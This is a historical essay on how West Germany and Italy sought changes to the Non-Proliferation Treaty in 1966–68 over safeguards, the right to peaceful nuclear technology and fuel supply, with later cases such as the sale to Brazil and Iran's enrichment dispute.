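# West German and Italian demands in the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations: peaceful use, duration and withdrawal

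## The treaty and where West Germany and Italy stood

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it between 1966 and 1968. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. West Germany and Italy, two American allies without nuclear weapons, spent much of the negotiations trying to change the text. Both were building up civil nuclear industries and worried that the treaty would hold back their reactors, fuel and exports. Between them they asked for a right to peaceful technology, assured supplies of fuel, access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, a limited duration for the treaty, easier withdrawal and extra votes for countries with reactors.

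The treaty is a bargain between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that do not. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives to anyone (Article I). All other parties promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept inspection of their civil nuclear industry. In return they keep access to civil nuclear technology, and every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Article VI). France and China did not join until 1992. Most West German and Italian demands concerned six other articles.

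| Article | What it deals with |
|---|---|
| III | Inspection of civil nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna |
| IV | The right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and exchange of equipment, materials and information |
| V | Access for non-nuclear-weapon states to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions |
| VIII | Amendments and review conferences |
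| IX | Signature, ratification, entry into force and the definition of a nuclear-weapon state |
| X | Withdrawal, and a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty continues |

### How the drafting worked

The formal negotiations took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee, a disarmament conference in Geneva that Washington and Moscow had set up in 1961. Five members came from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance. Italy had a seat. France had one too, but left it empty because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise. The American and Soviet heads of delegation, usually William Foster and Alexei Roshchin, were its co-chairmen. Foster also directed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which later wrote a secret history of the talks. According to that history, every attempt to set up working groups failed, so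 all business took place in meetings between the co-chairmen, plenary sessions and occasional informal gatherings. In practice, the co-chairmen agreed on a text, other members proposed amendments, and an amendment reached the treaty only if both co-chairmen accepted it.

West Germany was not a member of the United Nations and could only observe in Geneva, so Bonn worked mainly through Washington. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the Americans as mediators who often took German demands to the Soviet side, without naming Bonn if another government had made the same demand. She cites one count that put Bonn's demands in April 1967 at 52 points.

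Both allies could also speak in the North Atlantic Council, where NATO governments consult one another, but consultation began badly. By December 1966 the two superpowers had tentatively settled Articles I and II. The allies knew about the talks but had not seen the wording, and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, attacked Foster in public. Washington then spent months explaining the two articles to Bonn and took more care to consult first. On 17 May 1967 the council gave what ACDA calls a "green light" to put forward an incomplete draft, though the Italians and Germans acquiesced reluctantly. On 31 October it did the same for the American wording on inspections, which went to the Soviet delegation two days later.

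The two allies did not always act together. That same October, Bonn tried to persuade its European partners to support an amendment on inspections that ACDA believed Moscow would never have accepted. At the last minute the Italians declined to join, and the attempt collapsed.

None of this gave an ally a veto, but Bonn had strong leverage because the Americans knew that a treaty without West Germany was worth much less to the Soviet Union. Roshchin told Foster privately that the Soviet Union would postpone its final ratification until West Germany had ratified, and Moscow held to that position until November 1969. ACDA's history needs some care as a source because it is based on the agency's own files and discusses both countries under the heading "Problem Countries". It gives German and Italian arguments second-hand, as reported by officials who wanted the treaty finished.

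| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August 1967 | The United States and the Soviet Union submit separate but identical drafts in Geneva, with no text yet for the safeguards article |
| 18 January 1968 | First complete draft, again as two identical texts |
| 11 March 1968 | First joint American-Soviet draft, with Swedish and British amendments |
| May and June 1968 | The co-chairmen revise the draft during the UN General Assembly, which commends the treaty on 12 June |
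| 1 July 1968 | The treaty opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington |
| 28 January 1969 | Italy signs |
| 28 November 1969 | West Germany signs |
| 5 March 1970 | The treaty enters into force |
| 2 May 1975 | Italy and West Germany deposit their ratifications |

The co-chairmen agreed to changes in May 1968 because they needed more votes. On 13 May their delegations in New York estimated that only 60 to 80 of 124 states were ready to support the draft resolution as it stood. Two days later they decided to work out "cosmetic changes" to the resolution and the treaty that would win support without changing the substance. Some of these changes affected the articles on peaceful use and peaceful explosions, though they answered Mexican and Yugoslav requests more directly than German or Italian ones.

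Domestic politics partly explains the gap between the two signatures. Kiesinger led a coalition of Christian Democrats, who disagreed among themselves about the treaty, and Social Democrats, who mostly favoured it. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, Kiesinger never approved the treaty. His foreign minister, the Social Democrat Willy Brandt, became chancellor in October 1969, and West Germany signed the following month.

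### Two civil nuclear industries in 1967

West Germany had little nuclear power in operation in 1967 but much more on the way. The European Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power plants in Germany* lists three power reactors that had started by the end of 1966 and were feeding the grid: Kahl (16 megawatts (MW) gross), a multi-purpose reactor near Karlsruhe (58 MW), and Gundremmingen on the Danube (250 MW). Their combined output was 324 MW, about a quarter that of one large 1970s reactor.

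Bonn described its plans in a statement for the IAEA's *Progress in Peaceful Applications of Nuclear Energy During the Year 1966/67* (1967). Two more demonstration plants, Lingen and Obrigheim, were due to start in 1968. In mid-1967 electricity companies had decided to build stations of 600 MW at Würgassen and 640 MW at Stade, entirely with their own money. Bonn expected at least 11 nuclear stations and experimental power reactors by the early 1970s, with a combined output of 2,150 MW. Federal spending on nuclear research and engineering rose by about a fifth in 1967, to DM 800 million, and the federal states added DM 250 million. A plant under construction at Karlsruhe was designed to reprocess 35 tons of spent fuel a year, separating the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. Karlsruhe was also the centre of work on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they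 burn.

Bonn used the same statement to promote German industry, which it said could now offer light-water power stations that were competitive in quality and price. Lahti also finds that West Germany was becoming a supplier of nuclear equipment by the mid-1960s, and the State Department wanted it to attend meetings of Western exporters. A treaty that slowed or burdened German firms would therefore have hurt them just as they were entering the market.

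Italy had started earlier, and in 1967 it had more nuclear capacity running than West Germany. Carlo Salvetti, vice-president of the national nuclear committee, gave the figures in Euratom's *Bulletin of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1967). Italy's three stations were Latina (210 MW), Garigliano (170 MW) and Trino Vercellese (270 MW), and Salvetti expected them to yield about 270 kilograms of plutonium a year. A government advisory committee thought Italy could install some 3,000 MW more between 1970 and 1975. The nuclear committee's budget had risen from 75,000 million lire for its first five-year plan to 150,000 million for its second. Late in 1966 the nuclear committee had agreed with the Ministry of Defence on a nuclear-powered supply ship.

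Salvetti found it inconceivable that Europe, and Italy in particular, should rely only on imported plant and know-how. He also wanted Italian firms to compete with firms outside the European Community for exports to less industrialised countries. Rome was bargaining for an industry that was still mostly planned, and much of the plan was never carried out, though nobody could have known that in 1967. The IAEA's *Italy* (2025), a page in the agency's reactor database, shows only one later Italian power reactor, Caorso, which joined the grid in 1978. All four Italian power reactors have since closed.

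Both programmes depended on American fuel. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, and light-water reactors such as Gundremmingen, Garigliano and Trino need uranium in which an enrichment plant has raised that share. Neither country had such a plant, and the countries of the European Community accepted for the time being that they would buy from the United States. Lahti puts the ceilings on those supplies at 2,500 kilograms of uranium under the agreement between Washington and Bonn, and 70,000 kilograms under a separate agreement with the Community's nuclear body. She also cites a suggestion that cheap American fuel gave Washington quiet leverage over whether Bonn signed the treaty, but finds no sign that Washington used it openly. Italy was working on a heavy-water reactor that would avoid the need for enrichment by running on natural uranium, but in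 1967 it had not yet decided to build the prototype.

### Safeguards, the IAEA and Euratom

Safeguards are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A plant's operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare those accounts with what they find on site. They matter because an ordinary power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and a country that reprocesses the spent fuel can use that plutonium in a bomb. American officials estimated that West German reactors would produce about 400 kilograms of plutonium by early 1968, enough for many weapons.

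Two organisations, the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), already carried out nuclear inspections. The IAEA, whose members included countries from both sides of the Cold War, had agreed on its first safeguards, for small reactors, in 1961. It had only 12 inspectors while the NPT was being negotiated. Euratom ran its own system for the civil nuclear material of its six members, West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's checks as inspection by allies and wanted the IAEA to inspect everyone. West Germany and Italy wanted to keep Euratom's system, partly because it also covered France, and they did not want two sets of inspectors in the same plant. They and their partners also feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The United States replied that a host country could refuse individual inspectors.

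This dispute held up the complete draft until January 1968. The compromise in Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards but lets it make its agreement with the agency "individually or together with other states". Both co-chairmen understood this to mean that Euratom could negotiate for its members as a group. Euratom would go on inspecting, and the IAEA would verify the results. The two bodies did not sign their agreement until 1973, which is the main reason ratification took so long. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976) records that all five Euratom members without nuclear weapons deposited their ratifications on the same day, 2 May 1975.

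### Why countries without a bomb objected

In October 1954, when the Western powers agreed to West Germany's rearmament and entry into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that the country would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its own soil. But he made that promise to allies, and it did not cover weapons built abroad or received from someone else. The NPT would cover both, and West Germany would be making its promise to the Soviet Union as well. Lahti concludes that Bonn particularly disliked giving Moscow such a commitment and getting nothing for it.

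West Germany also worried about its status. Wilhelm Grewe, its ambassador to NATO, told American officials that the 1954 settlement had rested on equality with France and Britain, and that the treaty would end up "institutionalizing inequality" in Europe. Officials who dealt with Bonn tended to think that this worry, together with resentment of a deal between the superpowers, mattered more to the West Germans than any technical concern.

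The commercial complaint was still a serious one. Under the treaty, West Germany and Italy would have to admit inspectors to their plants, while their American, British, French and Soviet competitors would not. France belonged to Euratom but would not sign the treaty, so if it also escaped Euratom's checks, French firms would gain an advantage inside the common market. The Germans also feared that countries with weapons programmes would gain civil benefits, or "spin-off", from military research. Some American officials suspected that Bonn mainly wanted to keep its own nuclear option open, and US intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. But Canada, which no one suspected of wanting a bomb, also objected to one-sided inspection.

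The United States could not remove the imbalance from the text because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors to its own territory. Instead, on 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson made a voluntary offer. Once safeguards were applied under the treaty, the United States would accept them on all its own nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union showed no interest in making one. Brandt said that the American offer could eliminate West Germany's worry about competition. In the declaration it filed with its ratification in 1975, West Germany stressed the "vital importance" of the American and British undertakings and hoped that other nuclear-weapon states would follow.

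## The right to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV)

President Johnson's offer of December 1967 evened out some of the burden of inspection, but West German ministers also worried that civil spin-offs from weapons research would give the nuclear powers a commercial advantage. Inspections could not address that worry, and Article IV was partly a response to it. The worry has faded, but governments still argue over the article, most of all over Iran.

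### The spin-off argument

One argument against the treaty was that weapons research yields know-how that civil industry can use, and only five countries would be allowed to carry on such research. Their reactor builders and fuel companies would have knowledge that was unavailable to everyone else, and because the drafts of early 1967 had no end date, the treaty would make that advantage permanent. The secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records that Brandt raised this "spin-off" problem in a Bundestag speech early in 1967. On 8 February he told Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, that there must be no discrimination against West Germany in peaceful nuclear development. Chancellor Kiesinger took up the subject with Vice President Hubert Humphrey in April. *Vice President's Visit III* (1967), a U.S. Embassy Bonn telegram on their talk, reports that Kiesinger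 hoped for solutions on research and spin-off, and that Humphrey said the United States would put its cooperation on civil technology into an agreement.

Foster replied to Brandt that people had greatly exaggerated the industrial benefits of military work. He and other ACDA officials followed up with information from American experience, arguing that spin-off had brought little, that weapons technology and civil technology were diverging, and that civil research was much more likely to produce progress. ACDA's history gives these conclusions without the supporting examples. The conclusions are plausible for warhead research but less so for military nuclear programmes as a whole. The American light-water reactor was developed from submarine reactors, and the United States built its enrichment plants to make material for bombs and only later used them to make fuel for its allies.

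The argument was weaker on what the treaty would prohibit. Articles I and II cover only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, not other military or civil uses of nuclear energy. In March 1967 the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, gave Foster a list of questions from Italian nuclear scientists, including whether European countries could build a common enrichment plant. Washington answered that nothing in the draft would prevent such a plant, or an Italian nuclear-powered ship, if the required safeguards were applied. Enrichment and nuclear ship propulsion, the two military technologies that had most helped civil industry, therefore remained open to Italy and West Germany.

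The right to peaceful nuclear technology did not cover nuclear explosives. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), a record of talks on 13 January, reports that the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, passed on a comment he had heard in Bonn that the ban on explosives might create "a commercial monopoly for nuclear states". Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told the Germans not to equate explosives with peaceful use in general. He said explosives were a small and so far uneconomic part of the field.

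West Germany's record was also evidence against the idea that a country needed a weapons programme to support a civil nuclear industry. German firms were already selling light-water power stations based on American technology with military origins, which Siemens licensed from Westinghouse and AEG from General Electric. They needed continued access to foreign technology, and a right to do weapons research would not have given them that.

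Gerhard Stoltenberg, the West German science minister, asked mostly practical questions when Foster came to Bonn in March. He worried that inspection would be discriminatory and asked whether instruments could replace inspectors. Foster told him that the treaty would not limit any peaceful use except explosive devices. He added that two men had needed only two days to inspect the Yankee reactor in the United States.

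American suspicion about Bonn's nuclear option extended to these technical complaints. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, traced all the German problems to one "unspoken consideration", which was Bonn's reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently without some progress on reunification. That may well describe part of Kiesinger's party, but it does not explain why the Italians and the Japanese, whose countries were not divided, also worried about peaceful use. Motive cannot be inferred from the demand alone, because a protected right to enrich and reprocess would suit a government that wanted to sell reactors as well as one that wanted to keep a weapons option.

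### From an American assurance to an article

Washington first answered such worries by saying that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited and left everything else permitted. If everyone accepted this rule, the treaty would not need an article on the right to peaceful use. Foster explained the rule on 13 January to Ambassador Knappstein, who welcomed it. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1969)*, an article in an American law journal, quotes Rusk giving the same rule to the Senate in 1968.

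Bonn did not want to rely on an American interpretation of the treaty. At the January meeting, Berndt von Staden, an embassy counsellor, asked whether the ban on helping others to make weapons might cover sales of fissionable material or computers, regardless of the seller's intent. In a note of 3 February, West Germany asked for a binding interpretation from the Soviet Union that would protect German nuclear research and industry against "inadmissible intervention" and guarantee that nobody could interfere with German cooperation abroad. Moscow never gave one. In May, Roshchin told Foster that the Soviet Union would not be bound by any unilateral interpretation of the treaty. He was objecting to an American statement about a future united Europe, but German exporters had little reason to expect Moscow to accept an American interpretation that protected their sales.

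Kiesinger said publicly on 27 February that West Germany could not sign unless the treaty guaranteed its peaceful nuclear development. The American draft of 3 March had a paragraph on the exchange of scientific information, but only in the preamble, which guides interpretation without imposing duties. Later that month Washington told Knappstein that it was willing to strengthen the language on peaceful use, but wanted the non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee to propose the change at a later stage. The Germans complained that they had to depend on others to sponsor even the changes Washington had accepted. An Italian diplomat made much the same complaint.

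Foster later explained the tactics to Roshchin. He said an article on peaceful use would be a useful concession to keep for the non-nuclear countries, because it was better for them to argue about that article than to attack compulsory safeguards.

On 7 April, West Germany sent a memorandum to the United States and other governments that stressed the need to assure peaceful nuclear development. Bonn held that controls should be neither obstructive nor discriminatory, and should not replace reliable existing systems. It also called for disarmament steps by the nuclear powers and for equality between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The next day, the State Department's intelligence staff wrote that they thought Bonn might now be trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame, though they had no direct evidence of such a decision.

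Within days Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Bonn's disarmament commissioner, was in Washington asking for a paragraph on peaceful use in the body of the treaty. The Americans again refused, saying that such "permissive" matters did not belong there. But in the American draft of 17 April, which Malin's paper includes, the drafters had moved the wording on peaceful use from the preamble to paragraph 5 of Article III, the safeguards article. Nothing in the treaty was to "prejudice the rights of the Parties in conformity with this Treaty" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, to trade in safeguarded material and equipment, and to exchange scientific information. Malin writes that most of the recent changes to the draft responded directly to German requests.

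Knappstein told Humphrey on the same day that Bonn's concerns about disarmament and civil nuclear energy had been "taken care of entirely", and that he had advised his government to support the treaty. Brandt was nearly as positive in the Bundestag on 27 April. He said that the country's future as a modern state depended on the peaceful development of nuclear energy, and that the treaty would not hamper it if the drafters took the German suggestions into account. He also pointed to a written American promise on fuel.

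The widely quoted phrase "inalienable right" came from a new Soviet draft that Roshchin gave Foster on 20 May. The draft had a separate article on the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Soviet delegation wanted to remove peaceful use from the safeguards article, where the Americans had just put it. Foster at first held the subject back as a bargaining chip. A week later he offered to consider a modified version of the Soviet article if Moscow accepted a clause in the preamble supporting automated safeguards. The two delegations agreed on both by 7 June, and Foster reserved the right to add to the article later. The exchange benefited Bonn, since the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) notes that the clause on automatic controls was itself a German request.

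That French note is a helpful check on the American account because France had stayed out of the talks and had no treaty to defend. It concludes that German objections on military questions had almost no effect, while those on peaceful activities, which Italy and others shared, changed the negotiation. It exaggerates the change in one respect, stating that the August 1967 draft confirmed the right to nuclear technology only in its preamble, although that draft already had a fourth article on the subject.

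### Mexico and the "duty to contribute"

Mexico, one of the eight non-aligned members in Geneva, took up the part that the United States had left open. It had already proposed an article on peaceful use in March 1967. An Italian delegate said at the time that his government would probably let the Americans present their draft if they supported, or at least did not oppose, the Mexican proposals.

The August 1967 text protected a right to take part in exchanges of information and to contribute to the development of nuclear energy, but it did not oblige any party to provide anything to others. On 19 September Mexico proposed to state the right to information positively and to add that parties in a position to do so had "the duty to contribute" to further development. Mexico's concern differed from that of West Germany, which already had a nuclear industry and wanted to keep others from obstructing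 it. Many poorer countries were still waiting for such an industry. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* describes how, after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, enthusiasts led these countries to expect that nuclear energy would let them skip stages of industrialisation, and how they became disillusioned.

The American delegation objected that Mexico's wording looked like an "open-ended obligation". On 28 September it suggested that parties should instead "cooperate in contributing". If the Soviet side rejected this, parties could have a right to contribute, as before. Washington approved a week later and added another alternative, in which the treaty would only encourage parties to contribute. Roshchin agreed that a duty was unacceptable, and on 18 November he accepted the softened article without change. On 28 November Moscow told its delegation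 not to present any amendments until the two sides had agreed on safeguards, so Mexico and the other members first saw the new wording in the draft of 18 January 1968.

Nigeria came closest to the original spin-off complaint. On 2 November it proposed that the nuclear-weapon states give the other parties, through the IAEA, "full scientific and technological information" on the spin-off from research on nuclear explosives, and let scientists from those countries work alongside their own experts on explosive devices. It is hard to see how the nuclear-weapon states could have done this without breaking their promise in Article I not to help anyone make such devices. The American delegation proposed a much smaller concession, a mention of information on peaceful applications of explosions, but Roshchin thought even this would reopen the question of amendments.

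The provision on spin-off therefore stayed in the preamble, where the parties affirm the principle that the benefits of nuclear technology, including "any technological by-products" of work on nuclear explosives, should be available to all of them for peaceful purposes. West Germany got the principle it wanted, but the preamble does not oblige any government to share a particular by-product.

### How the wording changed

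| Subject | August 1967 | January 1968 | Final text, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic right | "Inalienable right" to develop research, production and use for peaceful purposes | Same, now in a paragraph of its own | Same |
| Its limits | "Without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II" | Same | Same |
| Exchange | Right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange of information" | Same right, for "scientific and technological information" | Parties also "undertake to facilitate" the exchange, which now includes equipment and materials |
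| Help for others | Right to contribute, alone or with other states | Parties "in a position to do so" shall "cooperate in contributing" | Same |
| Who should benefit | Nobody in particular | Especially non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | Same, with "due consideration" for developing areas |

The right itself, in what became paragraph 1, has not changed since the Soviet draft of May 1967. The paragraph begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting", which makes it what lawyers call a savings clause. It presupposes that countries already have the right as sovereign states, and prevents anyone from reading the rest of the treaty as taking it away. For Bonn, the main point was that a Soviet diplomat could no longer argue that a German breeder reactor or a sale to Argentina breached the spirit of the treaty when no article prohibited it.

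Article IV covers "production" as well as "research" and "use". This matters because a country that could only buy and run reactors would depend on others for everything else. The phrase "without discrimination" addresses the German complaint most directly, although Article III still requires inspections only for non-nuclear-weapon states.

Article IV requires the right to peaceful nuclear energy to be exercised "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a country cannot use it as an excuse for making a weapon or helping someone else to get one. It does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. The Soviet draft of 20 May had a safeguards article but did not make the right depend on it, and later drafts did not add that condition. Under Article III, paragraph 3, safeguards must comply with Article IV and must not hamper economic or technological development. The omission of Article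 III from the condition in Article IV caused no trouble in 1968, but it became important once a party broke its safeguards agreement and went on claiming the right.

### What a supplier has to do

Paragraph 2 commits parties to more than the August draft did, but to less than Mexico wanted. Every party undertakes to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The word "possible" leaves room for refusals on grounds of security, cost or commercial secrecy. Only parties "in a position to do so" must help with further development, and each government judges for itself whether it is in that position. The article sets no quantity, price or deadline and does not list the technologies that a supplier must share, and there is no court where a state can challenge a refusal.

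A supplier may therefore decline to sell an enrichment plant, or may ask for stricter conditions than the treaty requires. The United States obtained such conditions in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. A supplier that refused all peaceful nuclear trade with a party in good standing would find it much harder to claim that it was facilitating the exchange of nuclear technology, as Article IV requires. In cases between these extremes, customers can appeal to the article but have very little means of enforcing it.

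From the beginning, the American government had in mind this distinction between letting an ally enrich uranium and teaching others how to do it. In March 1967 it told London that it would exclude its own enrichment plants from its voluntary offer of inspection, saying that it wanted to avoid spreading the technology. About a week later, it told Rome that a European enrichment plant would be compatible with the treaty.

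### West Germany's sale to Brazil

On 27 June 1975, eight weeks after it ratified the treaty, West Germany signed an agreement to supply Brazil with up to eight large power reactors and the technology for a complete fuel cycle, including uranium exploration, enrichment and reprocessing. No supplier had offered a developing country the whole cycle before. Enrichment and reprocessing alarmed the US government most, since either can provide material for a bomb. In May 1974, India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

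Brazil had no claim under Article IV because it was not a party to the treaty. In Geneva in 1967 it had tried to amend the first two articles so that countries without nuclear weapons could develop their own peaceful nuclear explosives, and it stayed out when that failed. West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil still broke no rule. Article III required a West German exporter to ensure that safeguards covered the nuclear material, and West Germany, Brazil and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement in February 1976. The agreement covered technological information as well as material and equipment, which was more than the treaty required.

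The co-chairmen also left a gap in the treaty. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others towards a bomb, but Article II does not forbid non-nuclear states such as West Germany to give such help. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had proposed a ban in 1967. Moscow was willing to accept it, but the American delegation did not want to reopen the first two articles. It reasoned that a non-nuclear country that kept to the treaty would hardly help another to gain a nuclear advantage. Washington might have welcomed the Egyptian clause in 1975, although nobody showed that West Germany meant to help Brazil build a weapon.

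American objections were therefore political. Senator John Pastore, who had insisted on safeguards in 1967, complained that an ally was creating a danger in America's backyard while American troops defended that ally. The Ford administration pressed Bonn for tight safeguards but did not stop the deal. President Jimmy Carter pushed harder, sending Vice President Walter Mondale to Bonn in January 1977 to ask the government to drop or delay the enrichment and reprocessing parts. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused to break a signed contract, and his government defended the sale as the kind of cooperation the treaty was meant to protect. Bonn issued the first licences for the sensitive technology in April 1977. In June it announced a halt to new approvals for reprocessing plant exports for the time being, but exempted the Brazilian contract.

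American suspicions had some basis, because Brazil began a secret enrichment programme of its own outside safeguards in the late 1970s. However, that programme used centrifuges rather than the German enrichment process, which never became commercial. Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, which joined the grid in 2000, two years after Brazil joined the treaty. The episode suggests that Article IV helped West Germany defend the deal politically against objections from its main ally. West Germany, the United States and other exporters responded outside the treaty. They met in London from 1975 and agreed on guidelines, published in 1978, that called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Many developing countries have since complained that such restraint itself breaches Article IV.

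### Iran and the right to enrich

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that years of undeclared nuclear work had put Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran has maintained that enrichment is part of the "production" of nuclear energy, to which it has an inalienable right.

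The negotiating history gives that claim some support. In its answer to the Italian scientists, Washington treated a safeguarded enrichment plant in countries without nuclear weapons as lawful, and later practice is consistent with that. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT entered into force, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty with Britain to enrich uranium together. Japan and Brazil also enrich uranium. American governments have nonetheless denied that the NPT contains a right to enrich. Wendy Sherman, then the chief American negotiator with Iran, correctly told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment, though it does not mention reactors either.

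A better argument against Iran rests on the limits of the right. Paragraph 1 protects only peaceful purposes, and only in conformity with Articles I and II, so a country that enriches in order to make a bomb has no protection. Iran denies any such aim. In 2005 the IAEA established that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but those fall under Article III, which paragraph 1 does not mention. The parties tried to fix this omission at the 1995 extension conference by agreeing that countries must exercise the right in conformity with Article III as well, but that was a political decision and did not amend the treaty. Still, the omission helps Iran less than it might seem, because without working safeguards other countries cannot know whether its enrichment is peaceful.

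In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Under the UN Charter such an order takes precedence over rights in other treaties, so the Council did not have to decide what Article IV means. The 2015 nuclear deal also left that question open. It let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, enough for power reactors, and the Council ended its earlier orders. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

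In talks in the spring of 2025, the United States demanded that Iran end all uranium enrichment on its soil, and Iran refused. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that June. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran, although Iran, Russia and China deny that the step was valid. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

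The bombing did not change the legal positions. If the Security Council's orders are back in force, Iran must suspend enrichment whatever Article IV means. If they are not, Iran can rely on paragraph 1 only while its programme is peaceful, and the dispute is over whether inspectors can establish that it is. West Germany never had to meet such a test in the 1970s because it enriched uranium with two partners, under inspection by both Euratom and the IAEA.

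## Guaranteed supplies of nuclear fuel and equipment

A right to use nuclear energy was worth little to a country that could not fuel its reactors. The light-water reactors that German firms were building needed uranium with about 3 per cent uranium-235, roughly four times the natural share, and operators had to replace part of the fuel every year or so. In 1967 only the five countries with nuclear weapons could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. The West's industrial plants all used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses huge amounts of electricity.

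Of the five, only the United States sold enriched uranium abroad on a large scale. Britain supplied some fuel to Euratom countries, and the Soviet Union did not start selling to Western customers until the 1970s. The United States also kept its enrichment technology to itself. In November 1967 an official of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American enrichment plants, told the Japanese that the treaty would allow research on enrichment, but that the United States would not share information on gaseous diffusion because it was too closely linked to weapons. The exchange appears in the second part of ACDA's secret history, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) released in full.

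This dependence threatened German exports as well as German power stations, because a foreign utility would hesitate to order a Siemens reactor that only the United States could fuel.

Italian officials had seen the problem early. In *Memo on US NPT Proposal*, Albonetti (1966), head of international affairs at Italy's nuclear committee, told the industry minister, Giulio Andreotti, that the most competitive reactors ran on enriched uranium and that he did not expect this to change. Naval reactors needed it too. Albonetti, who had prepared his analysis at the foreign ministry's request, objected to a rule in the American draft that let suppliers sell to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, while Britain, France and China could go on buying freely. At least in his office, the interest in fuel was not purely commercial. He also listed the industrial steps a country must take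 to make a nuclear weapon possible, and noted that at a certain stage it needs uranium-235 for defence as well as civil purposes.

### Rusk's letters to Bonn and Rome

American officials linked fuel supplies to safeguards from the start. In late March 1967, Vice President Humphrey indicated to Brandt that the United States would help West Germany obtain fuel once the safeguards question had been dealt with. In mid-April, the Americans told Schnippenkötter that they were prepared to give assurances on supply.

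Rusk put the promise in writing in a letter to Brandt on 17 April. The United States, he wrote in a passage quoted by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was prepared to supply "uranium enrichment services or plutonium" for Germany's domestic reactors. Under an enrichment service, the customer provides its own natural uranium and pays the plant to enrich it. The plutonium would have been useful for the breeder research at Karlsruhe. Rusk extended the promise to "any reactors Germany may wish to export", which addressed the worry about foreign orders. He sent a similar letter to Fanfani around the same time.

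The United States promised to supply fuel only within the limits of its capabilities and under its existing agreement with Euratom. For exported reactors, it would make a separate fuel agreement with the final customers, so West Germany could not itself promise them fuel. The promise also depended on adequate safeguards and on "the necessary legislative authority", which had to come from Congress. An American secretary of state could hardly have promised more, because the AEC could not sell fuel without legal authority. Still, the United States could refuse if it distrusted a buyer, if its plants were full or if Congress changed the law.

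The letter helped Brandt, who cited it in the Bundestag ten days later. It also helped the Americans resist changes to the treaty. In June a German diplomat asked why they had dropped some of the safeguards article's wording about the exchange of nuclear material and equipment by international organisations. Fisher replied that the commitments in Rusk's letter still stood, and that other wording in the draft covered cooperation between states.

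The United States had agreed to supply Euratom's members with fuel until 1995, but Article III would forbid parties to supply a country without nuclear weapons unless the required safeguards applied. Early in 1968 the members, including Belgium, asked what would happen if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree on those safeguards. Britain, asked the same question, said it could keep supplying a country that was still negotiating in good faith. The United States called such a failure a "largely theoretical possibility" and declined to settle the matter in advance.

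The AEC then drafted a letter to Euratom on future supplies of plutonium and enriched uranium that avoided an unconditional commitment. ACDA and the State Department wanted to add that the letter was based on the expectation of a safeguards agreement. According to the history released by the U.S. Department of State, the AEC objected that Europeans might read this as a condition and turn against the treaty, and Rusk left the sentence out. Washington then told its mission in Brussels not to work out what the letter would mean if the safeguards talks ran into difficulties. The vague wording did no harm, since American fuel kept arriving while Euratom and the IAEA negotiated.

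### A European plant and an Italian warship

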